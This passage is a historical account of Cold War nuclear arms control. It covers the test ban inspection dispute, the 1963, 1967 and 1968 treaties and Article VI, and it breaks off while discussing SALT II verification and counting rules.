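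By his own account in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) was reminded by Kuznetsov that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Dean explained that he meant something nearer eight to ten than two or three, and Kuznetsov answered, "then there can be no agreement." Dean had an obvious interest in clearing himself, although the aide who was with him confirmed his figures. The two men had talked informally and without an interpreter, so an honest misunderstanding is possible. Khrushchev may well have thought that the Americans had demanded more inspections after he had accepted their original number.

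On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025). The Soviet Union would accept at most two or three inspections and three stations. This was the last bargaining over numbers before the three powers turned to a partial ban.

### Whether the number was the real obstacle

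A simple calculation shows how much the gap between three and seven inspections a year mattered. By August 1962 American research suggested that 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Soviet scientists had earlier put the total at no more than 60. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site.

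| Inspections a year | One secret test among 15 events | Three tests among 15 | One test among 60 | Three tests among 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 52% | 5% | 14% |
| 7 | 47% | 88% | 12% | 32% |
| 10 | 67% | 98% | 17% | 43% |

The difference between three and seven inspections matters most when there are few suspicious events. A government that planned three secret tests among 15 such events would have about an even chance of escaping detection with three inspections, but only about one chance in eight with seven. With 60 suspicious events, it would probably escape either way. Dean also argued that the inspecting side would always keep visits in reserve, so a quota of three would amount to one. But inspectors could use intelligence to choose which events to inspect, and so do better than random selection.

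These differences were important but negotiable, and the American side was willing to bargain. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy would have considered six inspections or even five if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. They had not agreed on this. In his talks with Dean, Kuznetsov offered only visits by invitation, or wording so hedged that Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to enter. Without that right, even seven visits might have been worth less than three guaranteed ones.

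Khrushchev seems to have objected to inspection itself more than to any particular number of visits. In a letter of 7 January 1963 he told Kennedy that "in general, inspection is not necessary" and that he was offering two or three visits only to reach agreement. In December he had presented the offer as a way to help the president win support at home. To ease Khrushchev's fear of spying, Kennedy accepted any reasonable Soviet precautions on the inspectors' journey, provided the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. The precautions would have limited what inspectors saw without reducing their chance of finding a test, but Khrushchev still regarded inspectors as spies and did not raise his figure. In July 1963 he told the Western negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. ACDA dates the withdrawal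 of his offer slightly later, after the treaty was complete.

A full test ban also faced opposition in Washington. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only through "an energetic test program in all environments". That objection applied however many inspectors the Soviet Union admitted. Richards and Zavales doubt that a full ban would have won the necessary two thirds of the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections. A compromise at five would therefore not have removed the Joint Chiefs' objection or ensured Senate approval.

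Better science might have helped more than a better compromise. In the early 1960s seismologists found that they could tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave, instead of relying on the ground's first movement. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as the explosion's. By the late 1960s this and other advances had brought monitoring to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. With this knowledge, the negotiators would have had far fewer suspicious events to argue about.

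### A ban without inspectors

A treaty could avoid the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Eisenhower proposed this in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961. The Soviet Union rejected both proposals, mainly because the United States could have continued testing underground.

In the summer of 1962, neutral members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament revived the idea. Brazil asked why the committee did not concentrate on tests in the atmosphere and outer space, which it considered most dangerous. Sweden's Alva Myrdal supported the proposal on 1 August and hoped to add underwater tests (*Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fourth Meeting*, 1962). She argued that agreement should be possible immediately, because banning these tests required no inspection and gave nobody reason to fear espionage. She also favoured Mexico's suggestion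 to set a date for the last test, possibly 1 January 1963, which would have spared the powers an argument about who should stop first.

On 27 August the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, a full ban with inspections and a partial one without them. The Soviet Union rejected both. Two days later it offered its own ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it also wanted underground testing to stop, without inspections, while talks continued. The two sides now agreed on which tests a treaty could ban without inspections, but not on whether to halt underground tests in the meantime. After the Soviet tests of 1961, the Western governments would not rely on another informal halt.

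Khrushchev dropped the demand for a halt on 2 July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had given both leaders a reason to reduce tension, and Khrushchev had welcomed a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was preparing its first nuclear test and quarrelling openly with Moscow. Both powers also had less to lose from the treaty, because they had just completed their largest series of tests and had begun testing underground. The records do not show which of these reasons mattered most.

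In 1962 a US panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that the United States could adequately monitor the atmosphere and the oceans from outside Soviet territory, but would have difficulty detecting tests in space or in inland waters. The American government accepted the risk of missing such tests in the partial treaty, but still insisted on inspectors for underground tests.

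Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham opened talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Kennedy had told Harriman to try for a full ban first. The US delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts told him the Soviet seismologists were all away or unavailable. The negotiators soon turned to the August 1962 draft of a partial ban, which included a right to withdraw and an exception for peaceful explosions. On 17 July the United States gave up the exception and the Soviet Union accepted the right to withdraw. The Soviet Union also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but settled for a promise that the three governments would discuss it with their allies.

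The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty has five short articles and doesn't provide for inspectors, a control commission or any other form of verification, so each party has to rely on its own national technical means to detect violations.

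### Assurances to the military

Kennedy thought he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate. He discussed their opposition privately with their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, on 9 July, before Harriman left for Moscow, according to the Acronym Institute (2007). The Chiefs eventually supported the treaty on four conditions:

- The United States would carry out an extensive programme of underground tests.
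- It would maintain modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes.
- It would remain ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations.

Kennedy accepted them, and his administration took several senators to the signing in Moscow. The physicist Edward Teller told the Senate that the treaty would give away the country's future safety, but the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory supported it as long as underground testing continued. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two thirds, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963.

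The first condition protected testing that a full ban would have ended. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that Kennedy had won the Chiefs' testimony "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Kennedy may have had to accept the Chiefs' conditions, since they could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it.

### Underground testing and the 1996 treaty

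The treaty worked well as a public health measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout decreased greatly. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. China conducted the last atmospheric test, in 1980.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' development of weapons. The superpowers had to move their tests underground, at some extra expense, but they did not have to stop testing. This helps explain why they could ratify the treaty within ten weeks of signing it.

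In the preamble, the three governments also declared that they sought an end to all nuclear tests and would continue to negotiate for one. A month after the treaty entered into force, Peru's delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that enthusiasm should be tempered until the treaty covered every kind of test (*First Committee, 1325th Meeting*, 1963). But the Soviet Union returned to its position that national means were enough to verify a full ban, and the United States returned to its proposal of seven inspections. Governments briefly took up the subject again in the late 1970s, and full negotiations among many states began only in January 1994.

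The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It provides for on-site inspections, but governments cannot demand one until the treaty is in force. All 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

As of 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. US opponents continued to argue that nobody could verify a full ban, although the National Security Archive notes that by 2003 instruments could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability.

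## Outer space and nuclear non-proliferation, 1963–1968

The test ban of 1963 turned one item from the disarmament plans of 1962 into a separate treaty. Two more items followed within five years: a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and a promise not to spread nuclear weapons to more countries. Both began as sets of principles in the UN General Assembly and became binding treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union joined.

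### The space resolutions of 1963

For several years the Soviet Union would agree to keep weapons out of space only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles, according to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, a short history of the negotiations. The Soviet Union dropped this condition after the test ban. On 19 September 1963 Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Stevenson said the United States had no intention of putting them there.

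The Assembly adopted resolution 1884 without a vote on 17 October. It welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space.

The American government deliberately chose this weak form. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement, but Kennedy thought a resolution would avoid problems with Congress. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said a mere declaration of intentions also made a right of withdrawal less important. Rusk told the meeting that they were starting at the bottom of a "ladder" of obligations and would see how far up they went. William Foster, who headed the US disarmament agency, expected they might come back to a treaty. Lipson's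 account of informal agreements fits this case well, because the officials explained beforehand why they preferred not to be bound.

They also argued about which weapons to mention. The Joint Chiefs wanted the text to refer only to "weapons of mass destruction", which might allow small nuclear weapons in orbit, perhaps for use against missiles. Rusk replied that if anyone asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, the United States would have to say yes or stay out of the arrangement. The resolution names nuclear weapons.

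On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Its nine principles deal with matters other than arms control, such as who pays for damage caused by a falling satellite and what duties states have to astronauts in distress.

### What the 1967 treaty added

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a space treaty on 7 May 1966. A Soviet spacecraft had made the first soft landing on the Moon a few months earlier, and the State Department worried that people would land there before governments had ruled out territorial claims. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted their drafts on the same day in June. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, the US negotiator Arthur Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80 per cent of the content before talks opened, largely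 because both had copied from earlier texts.

The United Nations (2002) prints the treaty and the Declaration in one collection, which makes the borrowing easy to follow.

| Subject | 1963 resolutions | 1967 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in space | The Assembly calls on all states to refrain from placing them there | The parties undertake not to place them there |
| Helping another state to do so | States should not cause or encourage it | No such clause |
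| Military use of the Moon | No weapons of mass destruction | Also no bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres |
| Territorial claims | None allowed | None allowed |
| Damage from falling objects | The launching state is liable | The launching state is liable |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Not mentioned | Open to other parties on a basis of reciprocity, with advance notice |
| Watching launches and flights | Not mentioned | States consider requests and agree on terms case by case |
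| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | Possible on one year's notice |

The ban on orbiting weapons in Article IV repeats resolution 1884 almost word for word. The main change is in the verb. In 1963 the Assembly called on states "to refrain" from placing these weapons in orbit, and in 1967 the parties undertook not to do so.

Two disputes held up the talks in August 1966. The United States wanted access to stations on the Moon "at all times", while the Soviet Union wanted visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Americans feared that a government could then refuse all visits to its own stations if it never asked to visit anyone else's. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country that let one party build a satellite-tracking station on its soil offer the same to every party. Rusk said he could not compel other countries to do this, and Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia objected too. In the autumn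 the Soviet Union gave up its demand on tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocity on the Moon.

Countries without space programmes had some influence on the result. Brazil got a promise that exploration would benefit all countries moved from the preamble, where it would have had little legal effect, into Article I. India tried to have conventional weapons banned in space as well but failed.

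The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. It needed only five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so no other country could delay it. It entered into force on 10 October 1967, a week short of four years after resolution 1884.

### A ban without inspection of launches

When Eisenhower first proposed a ban on weapons in space in 1960, he asked for verification through the United Nations. Two years later, a committee of American officials studied the idea for Kennedy and unanimously advised against any ban (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*). The committee thought inspectors would struggle to find a small warhead even before launch, and that nobody could detect one in orbit. Defense officials also disliked inspection because the United States was launching spy satellites in secret, and foreign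 inspectors near its spacecraft might have learned what the satellites could do. The transparency–security trade-off, which usually explains Soviet refusals, therefore applied to the American side as well.

Kennedy rejected the advice. In July 1962 he asked whether insistence on inspection "must be maintained on all subjects" and ordered a study of what the United States could detect by its own means. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 192* (Kaysen, 1962) records that in October he approved his officials' recommendations on a separate measure for space. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow, too, had been "very wary" of possible inspection requirements. Garthoff said there would be none, and Gromyko made his public proposal soon afterwards.

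A binding treaty made verification more important, because a government that finds a violation has to decide what to do about it. *Bombs in orbit?*, published in The Space Review, traces the debate through American documents. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify whether an object in orbit carried a nuclear weapon. According to a February 1967 memorandum, a well-disguised weapon might be impossible to identify, though confidence in detecting the launch was very high. Yet the US delegation had instructions to leave the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

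The administration answered that a few hidden weapons would not upset the balance. A useful force of orbiting bombs would need many satellites and a large support system, which observers on the ground would notice. Hidden weapons would have mattered more with each cut under general disarmament, but the space treaty left every missile on Earth in place.

The treaty was less clear about what counted as placing a weapon in orbit. Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful test of a missile designed to brake before completing an orbit and approach the United States from the south, where the US had little warning radar. In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the tests and said they did not break the treaty because the missiles had carried no warhead and had not completed an orbit, and because the treaty did not ban development.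 Some State Department officials disagreed, since Article IV does not mention complete orbits, but the administration overruled them. The Space Review attributes the decision largely to the need for Soviet help in finishing the non-proliferation treaty.

The lack of inspection remains a weakness. In 2024 the US government accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. President Vladimir Putin denied it, and as Porteous points out, the treaty contains no procedure for settling the matter.

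### Five principles on non-proliferation

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, which increased the pressure to stop other countries from doing the same. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965). The eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen Nation Committee had drafted the resolution, which gave negotiators five principles for a treaty.

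| Principle of 1965 | Where it went in the 1968 treaty |
|---|---|
| No loopholes that would let any state spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly | Articles I and II, on transfer and acquisition |
| An acceptable balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states | Mainly Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI, on disarmament |
| A step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular | Article VI |
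| Acceptable and workable provisions to make the treaty effective | Article III, on inspection, and Article VIII, on review conferences |
| No harm to regional treaties that keep out nuclear weapons | Article VII |

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

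### Nuclear weapons within NATO

The United States and the Soviet Union could both endorse a non-proliferation treaty without loopholes while disagreeing about what counted as a loophole. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe and had proposed a "multilateral force", a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet government objected most to giving West Germany a share in it.

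The American draft treaty of August 1965 would have permitted the fleet as long as no additional state or organization gained an independent power to use nuclear weapons. In practice, Washington would have kept a veto over firing. The Soviet draft of the following month would have banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to alliances or individual states, and barred non-nuclear states from any share in owning, controlling or using them. Read strictly, it also threatened existing NATO arrangements under which allied pilots trained to deliver American bombs in wartime.

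A change in American policy made a settlement possible. Few allies wanted the fleet, and by 1966 Johnson had largely given it up. *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), a Soviet record of Gromyko's conversations in New York, covers his discussions with Rusk and Goldberg that autumn about wording on transfers through an alliance. By the end of the year the two sides had the outline of Articles I and II.

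Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This covers alliances as well as countries, so it rules out a jointly owned fleet. The nuclear-weapon states also promise not to help others make or acquire the weapons. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or acquire them.

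The treaty's articles do not cover aircraft, missiles without warheads, joint planning, or American bombs that stay under American control on an ally's territory. In 1967 the US government wrote down its interpretation of the treaty for its allies and showed it to Soviet officials, who did not challenge it. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Foster told the allies that Moscow would have no say in what they consulted about, and that Gromyko had said consultation was not the subject of the treaty. Under the American interpretation, the treaty would also stop applying once a decision had been made to go to war, which is when American officers might hand over the bombs.

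Like the two governments in 1961, the negotiators left a disagreement out of the text. Theirs, over nuclear sharing, caused less trouble because neither side had to resolve it to carry out the treaty in peacetime, whereas the 1961 dispute over retained arms would have come up at the first inspection. The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) notes that nuclear sharing attracted little attention for decades but now comes up increasingly at meetings of the treaty's parties.

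### Inspectors for the non-nuclear states

When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, they left Article III blank, which was to cover safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already ran such a system on a small scale. However, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had their own inspectors under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and wanted to keep them. The Soviet government saw this as allies inspecting one another.

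The bargaining lasted through the autumn. Nonproarchive (2023), an online collection of American documents, describes a Soviet compromise proposal that would have required non-nuclear states to accept safeguards and barred inspectors from hampering those states' technological development. A US State Department history lists an American proposal on 2 November, a Soviet suggestion a week later, and then an "impasse" within NATO. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1967, the Eighteen Nation Committee adjourned in December with the safeguards article still unfinished. The two powers completed it on 18 January 1968.

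The final article works in four steps:

1. Each non-nuclear state accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.
2. No party may supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.
3. Inspectors must avoid hampering the country's economic or technological development.
4. States sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA, either alone or together with others. They begin negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements take effect within 18 months after that.

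The option to sign "together with other States" solved the Euratom problem by letting Euratom make one agreement for its members and keep its own inspectors, while the IAEA checked their work. Some allies still had doubts about whether the treaty was compatible with NATO and Euratom. A background paper for a June 1968 NATO meeting, also summarized by Nonproarchive, deals with their questions.

Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would burden their companies and perhaps expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors escaped it. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA. The offers made the arrangement look fairer but excluded weapons factories. An inspector at a West German reactor could learn nothing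 about Soviet missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on thorough inspection without exposing their own forces.

The General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. According to a United Nations record, the resolution's sponsors tried to win votes by changing the text to "commend" the treaty rather than "endorse" it, as the Assembly had also "commended" the space treaty. Governments began signing on 1 July, and the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, a little over four years after the five principles.

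### Whether these were easy cases

Sceptics said at the time that the space treaty banned things nobody wanted to do. The *New York Times* described its benefits as "more psychological than practical", and the historian Walter McDougall later called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space peaceful. American documents partly support this view. A 1963 policy paper published by the U.S. State Department already favoured keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Orbiting bombs were also more expensive and less accurate than ground-based missiles.

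Still, parts of the American government wanted to keep the option. The officials who unanimously opposed a ban in 1962 must have seen some disadvantage in it, as must the Joint Chiefs when they tried to protect the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit. In June 1967, after newspapers reported a Pentagon plan for nuclear-armed satellites that would destroy missiles, the State Department advised internally that such a system would violate the treaty. The treaty therefore ruled out at least one system that the military had considered. Neither country had to give up a weapon it already had, however, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that he expected American military efforts in space to increase.

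The non-proliferation treaty also required little of the two powers. Neither wanted to give nuclear weapons away, and American law already barred the government from handing over control of them. The United States gave up a fleet that few of its allies wanted, which caused some friction with West Germany. The Soviet Union accepted NATO's existing arrangements and gained a German promise not to build a bomb.

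Other countries gave up more. American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Sweden had done research towards a bomb before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only five more countries have built nuclear weapons since 1968, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to this limited spread. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty did not bind several of the countries that most wanted a bomb.

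The objection is therefore right about the two powers, but it doesn't make the treaties trivial. The powers settled both matters before they or their allies had forces to dismantle, when a promise required them to give up the least. Neither treaty shows whether they could accept limits on weapons they already relied on, which the 1961 principles would have required from the first stage.

### Article VI and the duty to negotiate

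The non-nuclear states wanted something in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September Mexico proposed an article that would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures, including ending nuclear tests, ending the production of nuclear weapons, and eliminating existing stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted an article without the list.

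Under Article VI, each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on three subjects: effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control. The goal of 1961 thus became part of a legal duty, but only a duty to negotiate. It falls on all the parties, whereas Mexico had addressed it to those with nuclear weapons. The article does not name a forum, a first measure or a date by which talks must begin.

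Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives non-nuclear states 180 days to open talks with the IAEA, the body that will inspect them. It is easy to tell whether a country has met that deadline. A breach of Article VI, which requires states to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, is harder to prove, because a critic has to show that a government negotiated in bad faith or avoided negotiating. The Geneva talks of 1962 might well have met the good-faith requirement, since the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted long drafts and debated them for years.

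In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request came under an agenda item still called "General and Complete Disarmament" (International Court of Justice, 1994). It did not mention Article VI, but the Court discussed the article in its opinion of July 1996. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They described this as an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

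This reading went further than the wording of Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. Supporters of the Court can reply that negotiating in good faith makes little sense without an intention to finish. But no government can conclude a treaty alone, so one that negotiates honestly and fails may have done all it could. The opinion was also advisory, so it bound no one. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan over their failure to negotiate. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without ruling on whether anyone had broken the duty, because it found that there had been no legal dispute between the parties when the cases began.

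The parties still read Article VI differently. Many non-nuclear states argue that the nuclear powers violate it by modernizing or enlarging their arsenals and holding no disarmament talks. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. American officials have answered that Article VI sets no timetable and that disarmament depends on security conditions. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, a disarmament group, takes the non-nuclear states' side.

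The parties review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his eight-page draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards.

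Article VI was thus not the immediate cause. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) compares the deadlock with those of 2015 and 2022, when single regional disputes also prevented agreement. But Viet said that more than one section had caused difficulty, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still counts disarmament among the subjects that divide the parties. The failure left the parties with the same legal duties but no new common statement of what those duties require.

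The argument over Iran also shows how differently the treaty treats its two classes of members. Many Western delegations wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Board could make that finding because the agreement sets out what Iran must declare, and inspectors can compare its declarations with what they find. No body has similar power to judge whether the United States, Russia or China is negotiating in good faith.

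## US–Soviet and US–Russian missile limits, 1974–2026

The space and non-proliferation treaties did not remove any American or Soviet missiles. In the 1970s the two countries turned to limiting the missiles and bombers they relied on to deter each other. Three times, their leaders agreed on the outline of a treaty and left negotiators to write the text, with very different results.

| Agreement in principle | Treaty that was meant to follow | Signature | Entry into force |
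|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, November 1974 | SALT II | June 1979 | Never |
| Geneva, November 1985, and Reykjavik, October 1986 | INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| Geneva and Reykjavik | START I | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| Helsinki, March 1997 | START III | Never | Never |

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

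### The Vladivostok ceilings

The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles was temporary and allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which many US senators resented. On 23 and 24 November 1974, President Gerald Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, near Vladivostok. Their joint statement, *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), said that a new treaty would allow both sides "a certain agreed aggregate number" of strategic delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons from one country to the other. A second number would limit missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The statement gave neither number, but the leaders thought their negotiators could finish in 1975.

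On 10 December, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, handed the Soviet ambassador a secret summary, the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*. It allowed each side 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Ford had already announced both figures, in remarks that the Ford Library reprints, so their omission from the joint statement did little harm. The Soviets made a concession by accepting equal ceilings. According to a paper in the Reagan Library, Moscow had stopped insisting that American weapons in Western Europe count towards the US total.

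### Cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber

Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on how many delivery vehicles each side could have, but not on everything that counted as one. The first dispute concerned cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. Under the secret summary, a bomber's "air-to-surface missiles" with a range over 600 kilometres would each count as a delivery vehicle. The Soviet Union said this included cruise missiles, while the United States said the leaders had meant only ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches into a high arc.

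Both sides could cite the record to support their reading. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Vladivostok shows Ford offering to count "any ballistic missile" of the relevant range on aircraft, but Kissinger later initialled every page of the summary, which used broader wording. If the United States put 20 long-range cruise missiles on each of 100 bombers, all 2,000 missiles would count toward its limit of 2,400 under the Soviet reading, but only the 100 bombers would count under the American one. Limits on cruise missiles were also hard to verify, since nobody could tell from the outside how far one would fly or whether its warhead was nuclear.

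The second dispute concerned the Tu-22M, a new Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire. Soviet officials said it was a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe and Asia, so it did not count toward the limits. American officials pointed out that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way. Kissinger took a compromise on both weapons to Moscow in January 1976, but the Pentagon opposed it, and Ford, whom Ronald Reagan was challenging for the Republican nomination, did not pursue it.

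Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 and wanted deeper cuts. The Arms Control Association's *President Carter’s Admirable Arms Control Legacy* describes the Vladivostok level as "tentatively" decided, but the Soviet government regarded it as settled. In March, according to a Federation of American Scientists history, it rejected both Carter's preferred plan, which it considered inconsistent with Vladivostok, and an alternative that kept the 1974 ceilings and postponed the two disputes. Carter was legally free to ask for deeper cuts, but doing so delayed him by several months.

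The final treaty allowed each side 2,400 delivery vehicles at first, as agreed at Vladivostok. A bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted towards both that total and the limit of 1,320. A temporary protocol barred both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea until the end of 1981. The negotiators left the Backfire bomber out of the treaty. Instead, Brezhnev gave Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range or build it faster. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, along with another statement of principles, in which they promised "significant and substantial reductions" in a later treaty.

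### Counting missiles by satellite

Under SALT II, each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means, mainly photographic satellites, without inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, the launch tubes of a submarine in port or a bomber on an airfield, but its images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

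Under the negotiators' counting rules, if a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, all missiles of that type counted as having them, even those that carried only one. Radars and ships could detect such tests by tracking the warheads as they separated in flight. The same rule applied to types of launcher. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had single-warhead missiles in silos that resembled those of multiple-warhead missiles nearby, and it agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. Bombers with cruise missiles had to look different from other bombers, so the US Air Force added curved fairings, visible to Soviet satellites, to the wings of the B-52Gs that carried them.

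In its declaration of 18 June 1979, the United States counted 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 656 launchers for submarine missiles, and 573 heavy bombers (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

| What counts | Sum | US total | SALT II ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 1,054 + 656 + 573 | 2,283 | 2,400, later 2,250 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 550 + 496 + 3 | 1,049 | 1,320 |
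| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 550 + 496 | 1,046 | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 550 | 550 | 820 |

If the US Navy had replaced the multiple warheads on each of one submarine's 16 missiles with a single warhead, the total in the second row would still have been 1,049, because Soviet satellites could not have confirmed the change. The rule overstated some forces, but each side could apply it without going aboard the other's submarines.

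In the first row, the United States was 117 delivery vehicles below the initial ceiling but would have been 33 above the lower one, which was to apply from January 1981 according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Meeting the lower ceiling would have required little sacrifice, since many of the US bombers were old B-52s in storage. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles and would have had to scrap about 250 to do the same.

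The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States wanted the Soviet figures as proof that both sides were applying the rules in the same way, not because it needed them to verify the treaty. In earlier talks, the Soviet delegation had worked from American estimates of Soviet forces. According to the American negotiator Paul Warnke, his Soviet counterpart said when he handed over the data that this repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

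### The treaty the Senate did not approve

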